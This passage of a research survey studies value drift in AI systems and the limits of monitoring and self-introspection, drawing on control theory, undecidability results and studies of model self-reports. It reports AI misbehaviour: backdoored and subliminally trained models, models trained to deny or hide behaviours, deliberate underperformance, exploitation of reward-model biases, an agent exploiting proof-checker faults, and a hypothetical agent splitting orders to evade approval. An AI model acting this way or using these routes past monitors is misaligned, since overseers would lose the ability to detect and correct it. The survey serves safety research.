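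This can happen even in a system that passes the rank test, because the test assumes there is no unknown input. Suppose a system has a hidden number h and a measured number m, and m increases by h at every step. Two readings of m are normally enough to work out h. Now suppose an unknown input cancels exactly what h adds to m and raises h by 10% at every step. If h starts at 1 and m at 0, h grows to about 117 after 50 steps, but m stays at 0 forever, as it would in a healthy system where h was 0.

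A monitor given the starting value of h, which was 1, would predict a rise in m, so it would detect the problem after one step. In the second part of their work, Pasqualetti and colleagues designed a filter that uses the starting state and the equations, and proved that it catches every detectable input. If the filter has only an estimate of the starting state, it can miss inputs that fade as quickly as the error in that estimate. A trustworthy record of how a system started can therefore help detect inputs that would otherwise be missed, as well as help compare two versions of a goal.

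Noise makes the starting state harder to measure precisely. If h starts at 0.001, the difference from 0 may be too small to detect, yet the same input would raise h to about 14 after 100 steps without changing m.

### Would ordinary drift hide this well?

Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's equations and its full state at every moment, and who has unlimited computing power. Such an attacker can adjust the input to match h exactly, but nothing guides ordinary drift in this way. If the input subtracted 1 from m and added 0.1 to h at each step, m would reach 0.1 after two steps, 0.3 after three and 0.6 after four, so the monitor would soon detect the drift.

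Even without an attacker, drift can go undetected if the system's structure hides it. In the two-number model, even a monitor that knows the starting state can't detect a push that moves v and r equally. A language model that uses the same weights to act and to judge its actions may be close to this case, since one training update can change both its behavior and its judgment.

Training can also cause drift that the monitor can't detect, without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system for passing its monitor, changes that the monitor misses will survive while others disappear. The result may look more like the work of an attacker than a random fault.

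### Single readings, histories and test signals

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three kinds of monitor. The table lists what each can miss in the worst case.

| Monitor | Information it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Readings from one moment at a time | Any change in the state, and false readings that fit some possible state |
| Dynamic | Readings over time and the system's equations | Inputs that cancel in every reading |
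| Active | Readings over time, the equations and its own test signals | Inputs that cancel in every reading |

A static monitor checks only whether the current readings fit some possible state. If the state changes, the readings fit the new state, so the monitor detects no problem. The monitor that raised an alarm only at forbidden actions has a similar weakness.

Using the history of measurements helps a great deal. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) uses a standard test grid with 14 connection points as an example. An attacker can fool a static monitor there, which ignores past measurements, by corrupting as few as four measurements. A dynamic monitor, which uses the history, always detects corrupted measurements if it has an exact reading of the voltage angle at one point. Even with a good model of the grid, the monitor therefore needs one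 reading that the attacker can't alter.

Test signals don't improve on this in the worst case. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the response to the test and the response to everything else. The monitor can compute the response to the test in advance, and subtracting it leaves the same information the monitor would have had without the test. In the two-number model, a test that raises v by 1 also raises the gap by 1, whether v and r are still at 0 or have both drifted to 5.

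Test signals do help against less capable attackers. In a replay attack, someone records a system's normal readings and plays them back while interfering with it. If the monitor injects an unpredictable signal, the recording won't contain the system's response to it, which reveals the attack. A new question could likewise expose an AI system that answers every check on its goals by repeating an old report.

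Tests can also help with nonlinear systems, including language models, because the response to a test may depend on the hidden state. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes seemed normal until a prompt mentioned a fishing trip. A system that regularly tested itself on unusual prompts would be more likely to produce the bad answer, but it might approve of that answer if its standard had drifted too. Comparing the answer with one saved before the drift would reveal the change, and a fixed set of test questions with human labels could show which answer was right.

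## Do the limits of logic and computation add anything?

Saved copies and human labels help because they supply information that a monitor would otherwise lack. But Turing's limit on predicting whether a program will ever stop remains even if the monitor has the system's complete program, its current state and a correct statement of the goal, and the environment never changes.

### A system that switches goals when a program halts

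Turing's proof starts from the assumption that a checker could always tell whether a program halts. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the checker's answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping at once if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

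Li and colleagues use this result to prove a theorem about value drift. They take any program P and build a system around it with two possible goals. Goal 0 calls for action 0 at every step, goal 1 calls for action 1, and the principal wants goal 0 throughout. The system works as follows:

- It starts with goal 0 and a simulation of P that is ready to run.
- At each step it runs one more instruction of P, unless P has already halted.
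- If P has halted, the system switches to goal 1 and never switches back.
- It then takes the action that its current goal calls for.

Each step takes a finite time, even if P runs forever. The system drifts if P halts and otherwise keeps goal 0 forever. Anyone who could always tell from such a system's description whether it would drift could therefore also tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

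Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more concrete example. A program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. If the program instead changed its goal when it found such a number, certifying that it would never drift would mean proving the conjecture.

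If this program ever drifts, someone who watches it for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can show that it never will. For some goals, watching can't settle the question either way. If the goal is that every customer eventually gets an answer, a long wait doesn't prove failure, because the answer may still come, and past answers don't prove that every later customer will get one.

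The theorem is about predicting drift. In the system that Li and colleagues describe, the current goal is a single stored number, so the system can detect drift as soon as it happens by reading that number.

The theorem applies to outside checkers as much as to internal ones. However many computable checkers an operator combines, a single Turing machine can simulate them all, so the combination has the same limit. An adviser who always gave the right answer would have to be able to solve the halting problem, and showing that any person or device can do that would take a separate argument. In the deployment alias case, by contrast, one fact from outside the record was enough to settle the question.

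### What remains possible

The theorem rules out a checker that always gives a verdict, is always right, covers every system of this kind and looks ahead without limit. If the operator can do without one of these four properties, checking becomes possible.

Simulating a program can determine what it does within any fixed number of steps. This may be slow, but Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so if the checker finishes well before the time limit, its prediction about that program will be wrong.

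Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a machine can reach. But 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is right about every program using m bits of memory must use about m bits or more. A monitor that takes up a small part of a system's memory therefore can't be right about every system of that size, though it might be right about the one it runs on.

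Another option is to restrict the kind of system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend designing AI systems so that they always halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a full guarantee would have to cover every possible finite environment, and that no algorithm can always decide whether a system meets that standard either. This objection applies only if environments can be of any size. If the operator can cap their size, the number of cases is finite, though it may be far too large to check.

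A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a verdict. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs may run inside the core of an operating system. It accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

The last option is to accept some probability of error. Using random numbers in the checker doesn't help by itself. If a checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, someone could try the possible random numbers and take the majority answer. That would give a checker that is always right, which is impossible. But a checker can be right about most of the programs it is likely to be given.

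Pérez-Acle tested this on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% took a forbidden action. Among the longest unsafe programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that defeat a checker are therefore rare among random programs, though someone could design one. Random programs are a poor guide to AI agents, whose behaviour comes from training.

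### Arguments from undecidability to AI safety

Many arguments that AI safety is impossible to verify rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, such as "never prints the password", and not properties of the code itself, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

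The proof resembles the one for drift. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and a program Q has it. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P silently and then, if P halts, behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when P halts, so deciding the property would solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it.

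Melo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard of alignment. Li and colleagues point out that applying the theorem to value drift requires first showing that whether a program pursues the goal depends only on its inputs and outputs. This isn't true in their alias example, where the same program with the same inputs and outputs can be pursuing the right goal or the wrong one.

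Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. If a rule for turning each program into its next version makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will change its safety status. The proof treats keeping the same status after the update as a property of what the program computes, which is the kind of property Rice's theorem covers.

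This theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only once the system has stopped changing what it computes. Suppose each update makes a purchasing agent ask one more supplier for a quote, and the agent must spend no more than £1,000 on quotes. An agent that pays £10 per quote is within the limit with 100 suppliers and over it with 101, so this update rule does make a safe program unsafe. Another agent under the same rule asks only suppliers that quote for free. Its behaviour changes with every update, but it's easy to prove that it will never break the limit.

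Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, call it a "misreading" to think that undecidability rules out proving a particular program safe. Undecidability rules out only a single procedure that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. The usual way to prove a program safe is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out any violation. The proof then covers infinitely many steps without simulating them.

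For example, suppose the programmer of the system with two goals deletes the instruction that switches to goal 1. The system starts with goal 0 and no remaining instruction changes the goal, so it will always have goal 0.

A language model's program has no such instruction to delete. Its goals come from billions of weights, and nobody knows how to write down the property that an invariant would have to preserve. This is a serious obstacle to certifying that the model will keep its goals, but it comes from ignorance about how the model works. Better research could reduce that ignorance, and a proof of undecidability is not evidence that such research will fail.

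### Can a system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A system that relies on proofs might also try to prove that its methods of proof are reliable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this. If a theory is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a machine can list, it can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency.

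These limits have a modest effect on proofs of safety. Kang and Kim show that if a consistent theory proves that a program never does something forbidden, then the program never does it. If the program did it at some step, the theory could prove this by tracing the run to that step, which would contradict the first proof. Proofs of safety therefore rest on the assumption that the theory is consistent, but the same assumption covers every program, and logicians have studied it for a century.

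Errors in proof-checking software are a more immediate concern. Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 of the proof checker Lean fixed three faults that could have let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to get Lean to accept a proof of a contradiction. A second, independent checker can help with such errors, but it can't remove the limit Gödel found.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends Gödel's result from consistency to the reliability of a theory's proofs of particular claims. Suppose a theory T can prove the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some claim φ. Then T can prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore can't prove that its proof of a claim would be correct unless it can already prove that claim.

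The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ is true":

- If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, because it can check the proof. Together with L, this gives a proof of φ.
- T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
- By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Combining the two gives "if T proves L, then φ is true", which is L. So T has proved L.
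- By the first step, T therefore proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption means that T proves its own consistency, and the conclusion is that T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what this means for an agent that builds its own successor. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule using the same theory. To approve the successor without examining each future action, the agent needs to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. The agent could instead approve a successor with a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can often prove a weaker one consistent, but each generation could then prove less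 than the one before.

This difficulty is about whether the successor reasons reliably. The agent couldn't approve even a successor with exactly the right goal. If the agent relaxed its standard of proof in response, it might accept a successor that had drifted, but Löb's theorem doesn't make drift more likely or harder to detect.

### Trust without proof

One response is to replace certainty with probability. Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own notion of truth, because it could then contain a sentence that means "this sentence is false". In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found that such a language can contain probabilities for its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

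Their principle is that if the probability the system gives a claim lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Take the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 50%". If the system gave it 40%, it would be certain the sentence was true and should give it 100%. If it gave 60%, it would be certain the sentence was false and should give it 0%. Only exactly 50% is consistent. The principle allows this because the system can know its own probability to within any margin, but not exactly. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, as Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges.

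*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that a computer could in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical claims and revise them as it calculates for longer. They proved that the procedure learns what probabilities it currently assigns. For example, if it gives a claim a probability comfortably between 60% and 70%, it also gives a probability near 100% to the statement that it does so, and this second probability approaches 100% as the procedure runs.

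The procedure also treats its later beliefs as reliable, in roughly the way van Fraassen's reflection principle requires. Its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later probability being above 70%, is about 70% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this holds only when the procedure has access to its later beliefs with limited precision, because exact access would bring back the paradoxes.

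This trust is reasonable because the later beliefs come from the same procedure after more calculation. If something had changed the procedure, the theorem would no longer apply. A system checking itself for drift can't assume that it still runs the original procedure, because that is part of what it is checking. The theorems also concern beliefs about mathematics, which further calculation can correct, rather than goals.

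Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, come closer to the question of values. They study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. One of their theorems gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Rewards must depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. And whenever a complete plan is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that plan to be at least as good as its own choice. They call the resulting self-trust the product of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

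Even with a better assumption, such a theorem would cover only changes that the agent chooses. A purchasing agent that doesn't want to change its goals might still come to value speed over low cost because of a training update or a series of persuasive emails.

### An observer inside the system

The limits from Turing, Rice, Gödel and Löb apply whether the checker is inside or outside the system it checks. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a limit specific to observers inside the system they measure. Such an observer cannot distinguish all of the system's present states. The theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random.

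The argument needs two premises. First, the system includes more than the observer, so the system can be in different states while the observer's own state is the same. Second, the observer's conclusions are part of its own state, so reaching a different conclusion requires being in a different state. The observer therefore can't tell apart two states of the whole system in which its own state is identical, just as a monitor can't tell apart two runs with the same record in the proof by Li and colleagues. More memory doesn't solve the problem, because the observer is still only part of the system.

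The smallest relevant example has two bits. One bit, g, records the system's goal, and the other, m, is the monitor's reading of g. When the monitor works, m equals g, so a change of goal changes m.

| Goal g | Reading m | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Original goal, correct reading |
| 1 | 1 | Changed goal, correct reading |
| 1 | 0 | Changed goal, missed by the monitor |
| 0 | 1 | Original goal, false alarm |

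The monitor's own state is just m, so it can't distinguish the first situation from the third. But the theorem rules out only complete knowledge of the system's state, and the monitor needs much less than that. If the operator has good reason to believe that m always follows g, one bit is enough to detect drift.

Breuer's theorem therefore matters for value drift only when the states the monitor cannot tell apart have different goals, as they do here if the reading can fail. A device outside the system that reads both g and m can distinguish all four situations.

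## How well do language models notice changes in themselves?

In the two-bit example, the monitor could detect drift only if its reading m followed the goal g. A language model's statements about itself are a reading like m. Researchers can test how reliable these statements are by changing a model in a known way and then asking it about the change.

### Describing a tendency acquired in training

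Betley and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples that demonstrated a behaviour but never described it. The models could often describe the behaviour anyway.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). A model trained to prefer gambles to safe payments described itself as risk-seeking every time. A model trained to write insecure code described its code accurately in 82% of answers. Models trained to manoeuvre a person into saying a secret word showed awareness of the word in 72% of answers when it was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

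Bozoukov and colleagues produced almost the same results by adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. This suggests that training may push everything the model does towards risk, so that it chooses risky gambles and also says "risk" when asked what it prefers. The model would not need to examine its own behaviour to answer, but its answers would be accurate only as long as training changes its behaviour and its answers in the same way.

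Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that models' ratings of themselves can differ from their behavior. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as good or evil. Across 15 versions, the two measures still had a rank correlation of 0.79.

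After training on wrong trivia answers, the models' average harmfulness was 0.71 and their average self-rating for harmfulness was 0.62, on scales from 0 to 1. After the corrective training, the self-rating fell to 0.14 but harmfulness fell only to 0.43. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller models. The scales aren't directly comparable, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Still, anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair was nearly complete, when they could have found the remaining harm by testing the models' answers to the prompts.

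These changes were large and deliberate, whereas value drift is often a side effect of training for something else. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied 213 fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, that people had shared online. The researchers compared each version with its original on 1,523 harmful requests, then asked the fine-tuned version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. The models were right 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the test, while random guessing would have scored 33%. The detailed scores are close to what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

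### Is the description about the model itself?

A model that says it rarely gives in to pressure may be right only because most AI assistants rarely do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to separate a model's knowledge of itself from its general knowledge of AI assistants. They measured 12 models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and asked each model to predict how its own rate would vary across situations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour, where 1 would be perfect.

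| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own measured history | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same history | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the same questions, but predicting AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, from the same questions, predicting themselves | 0.35 |
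| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no more accurately when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Given a description of the situation, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

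The self-reports of newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were about as accurate as those of smaller models, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small gain. Where the newer models predicted themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because a model trained to love risk has one strong tendency that affects many of its answers, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a tendency appears. They suggest that no single pass through the network contains that information, because a rate exists only across many situations. A model could still infer the pattern from a log of its behaviour, but so could anyone else, and in this study another model did so better.

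Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviours in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

### Training models to report what they have learned

Fine-tuned models seem to contain more information about their behaviour than they normally report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a known behaviour into each of hundreds of versions of a model. They then trained one small add-on to the weights, called an introspection adapter, to make every version describe its own behaviour. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their trained behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, the largest model described 77% of behaviours not used to train the adapter, and the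 smallest described 38%.

The adapter also helped with models that other researchers had trained to deny their behaviour. An investigating agent using it identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. In one test, even adding a single vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which suggests that much of the information was already in the model. The poor self-reports were therefore a practical limit for these behaviours.

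But adapters often report behaviours that aren't there. When Shenoy and colleagues tried one on two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of the answers mentioned such behaviour. For models with other hidden behaviours, the figure was 16%. If one model in 20 underperforms deliberately, a single such answer raises the probability that a given model does so from 5% to only about 10%.

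Adapters are also worse at reporting older behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues found that the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10% when the behaviour was already present in the model on which they trained the adapter. Reports may also describe behaviours but omit the goal behind them. One model had learned 52 behaviours that exploited the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. It described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but its reports never mentioned the goal of getting high scores.

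Accidental changes are even harder to detect. Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report them, and the adapters got the direction of change right 44% to 73% of the time, compared with 44% to 65% for always giving the most common answer. In the hardest test, on new models and new kinds of harm, their own design scored 56% against 48% for Qwen and 52% against 51% for Gemma. Both projects also needed outside labels to train their adapters. Shenoy and colleagues used descriptions of the behaviours they had chosen to implant, while Yoshida and colleagues had to measure how each model had changed.

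### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a student model on those numbers, which never mention cats. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

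Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the effect may not occur with every kind of training.

Someone who searched the training data for cats would find nothing, even though the numbers must carry some trace of the trait, because the student learned it from them. Asking the student about animals before and after training would reveal the change, but only if someone thought to ask a model trained on numbers about animals. The student's answer after training is an accurate report of its preference, but it doesn't show that the preference is new.

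### Noticing an inserted thought

A model may describe its own tendencies correctly without consulting anything inside itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can detect internal changes by altering their activations directly. To find a pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when the prompt asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

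At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

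Nobody warns a model that its values are about to drift, so how well it does without an explanation of the experiment matters more here. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports the same basic effect in an open-weight 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even when the injection affected only the first turn of the conversation. Training helps a great deal. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), other researchers raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% with light fine-tuning, with no false alarms. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar contrast for an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour. Before training, almost none of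 the ways of asking about the state produced more reports than the control conditions did, but after training the model could name it without error. The information was available in both cases, so the low rates without training are a practical limit.

It is less clear what the models are detecting. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that they can't reliably tell a change in their activations from a strange input, so they may only be noticing that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the models' reports depended on those states. Both findings could be right. If the models only detect odd activations, they might catch a sudden insertion but miss values that had changed slowly enough to become normal for them.

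In another experiment, Lindsey made it appear that Opus 4.1 had answered a prompt with an unrelated word, "bread", and the model said the answer was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to check what it said against a trace of what it was about to say, so the check passes when both have changed. This is a small, staged case of drift that affects both a behavior and the standard used to check it. A check that compares only those two things doesn't have the information to detect such a change.

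Models seem to have no special advantage in detecting tampering with their own written reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that they spot edits to other models' reasoning about as well as edits to their own. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes the detection rates in earlier studies as modest and warns that models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed a change. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), judges the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

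### Reviewing one's own work

A model can sometimes describe a change exactly and still conclude that nothing has changed. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had 11 models translate short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. In Python 2, `5 / 2` gives 2, but in Python 3 it gives 2.5, so a translation that leaves the division sign alone can change the result. On the 20 programs with hidden traps like this, 40% of translations behaved differently from the original.

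Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the original and its own translation, without telling it who had written the translation, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 translations that had changed the behaviour. One model explained that division works differently in the two versions of Python, but concluded that "the behavior remains the same" because the translation used the same division operator.

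Six of the models approved none of their own faulty translations, and one approved all of them. Rejecting every faulty translation is useful only if the model also accepts sound ones, since a reviewer that rejects everything would never miss a fault. The models were fairly old by late 2026, with GPT-5.1 among the newest. The missing check was simple, as running both programs on the numbers 5 and 2 would have revealed the difference.

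Most work cannot be checked by running a program. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a model judge can recognise an improvement that came from a user's complaint. They put errors into good answers. In one example, they removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every user. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated feedback and once without. The researchers selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better.

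The judge preferred the real fix in 81% of cases when a small model, Qwen3-8B, had written the revisions, but in only 55% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. The real-conversation figures are less reliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro had also decided which revisions fixed the problem, and human annotators agreed with those decisions only weakly. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

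Gemini 3 Flash also judged other revisions less accurately when they concerned errors it couldn't fix without help, preferring the correct revision in 72% of those cases, compared with 88% for errors it could fix alone. A model's review of its own work may therefore be less reliable for errors it can't fix alone.

A better judge could usually find a planted error, but other feedback supplies information that no judge could get from the conversation so far. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They excluded such cases because they wanted feedback that applied to every user, but the example resembles a question about an operator's goal. The first request doesn't show whether the user wants a vegan recipe, so even a perfect judge of recipes would have to ask.

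### Checks that agents write for their own programs

The most detailed evidence on missed failures comes from Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They studied agents that write a program to do a task, run it, study its failures and improve it over several rounds. The finished program runs without calling a model at every step. They instructed the agents to write down the assumptions behind their rules and to add a check for each one.

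Cao and colleagues then changed the environment in ways that left the task possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half its usual performance, and a miss when its checks raised an alarm in fewer than half the episodes. The main agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol. The five domains were two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), a simulated online service whose need for computing power changes with demand, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report.

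The table compares the programs' own checks with two outside monitors. One, the outcome rule, raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual average. The other, the general monitor, learns the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when they leave it.

| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
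|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Programs written by six other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, missed 65% of failures in the online service. A drawback of the general monitor is that it also raised alarms for at least 40% of the changes that did no serious harm, and in Craftax it raised them on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The exact percentages are uncertain, especially in Kangaroo, where there were few programs and changes. Even in Seaquest, five changes caused most of the failures.

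Codex could recognise and repair most of the failures when asked to look for them. Cao and colleagues showed it the records afterwards, without saying which runs had changed, and it recognised a change in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes and in none of the unchanged ones. When they called it back to repair the failures that had raised no alarm, without telling it what was wrong, it fixed 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in the online service and AppWorld. However, in simulated ten-day deployments of Seaquest, even a perfect repairer would have added almost nothing if it had to wait for the program's own checks to call it.

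One Seaquest program shows how a check can miss a complete failure. The player's submarine has to rescue divers, and the program checked that the number on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. Cao and colleagues changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

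To test whether coverage was the cause, Cao and colleagues left the programs unchanged and added checks on other statistics in the same records. Adding 32 chosen at random cut the misses from 52% to 4% in Seaquest and from 65% to 4% in the online service. Adding statistics unrelated to the change made almost no difference. In Seaquest, tracking how often each check was confirmed, as well as how often it was contradicted, also cut the misses from 61% to 15%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

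Codex wrote much better checks when told what they were for. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions saying that a broken check was the only thing that would call the agent back. They predicted that Codex would still miss failures, but in new Seaquest programs, misses fell from 69% to 6%, mainly because every program now checked that rescues were still happening. In AppWorld, misses fell from 95% to 0%, even though a program there can't directly check whether its report is correct. The new programs instead compared the answers to separate requests that should have agreed.

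With the same paragraph, three open-weight models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld. Simply asking for more coverage did not help either. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed nothing but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

These agents' goals stayed the same, so the results don't all apply to value drift. The outcome rule worked because rescuing divers was still the right measure of success. The purchasing agent that rated its history with its drifted weights had no such measure, so its drift looked like an improvement. The results on repair apply even less, because an agent whose values had changed might repair its program to suit its new values.

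The results on coverage do carry over, and they suggest that many blind spots in self-monitoring exist because nobody wrote a check for evidence that was already in the record. Suppose a purchasing agent must get permission for any order above £10,000, and its monitor checks every such order for permission. If the agent starts splitting large orders into small ones, the check will never run, so it will never report a failure. The record would still show more small orders and no large ones, so a monitor that counted how often the check ran could detect that something had changed.

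## What happens when a system trains only on its own output?

A model gets no practice in a behaviour that is missing from its training data, just as a check that never runs can't detect a failure. This matters most for systems that write their own training data, because any behaviour they stop producing also disappears from the data.

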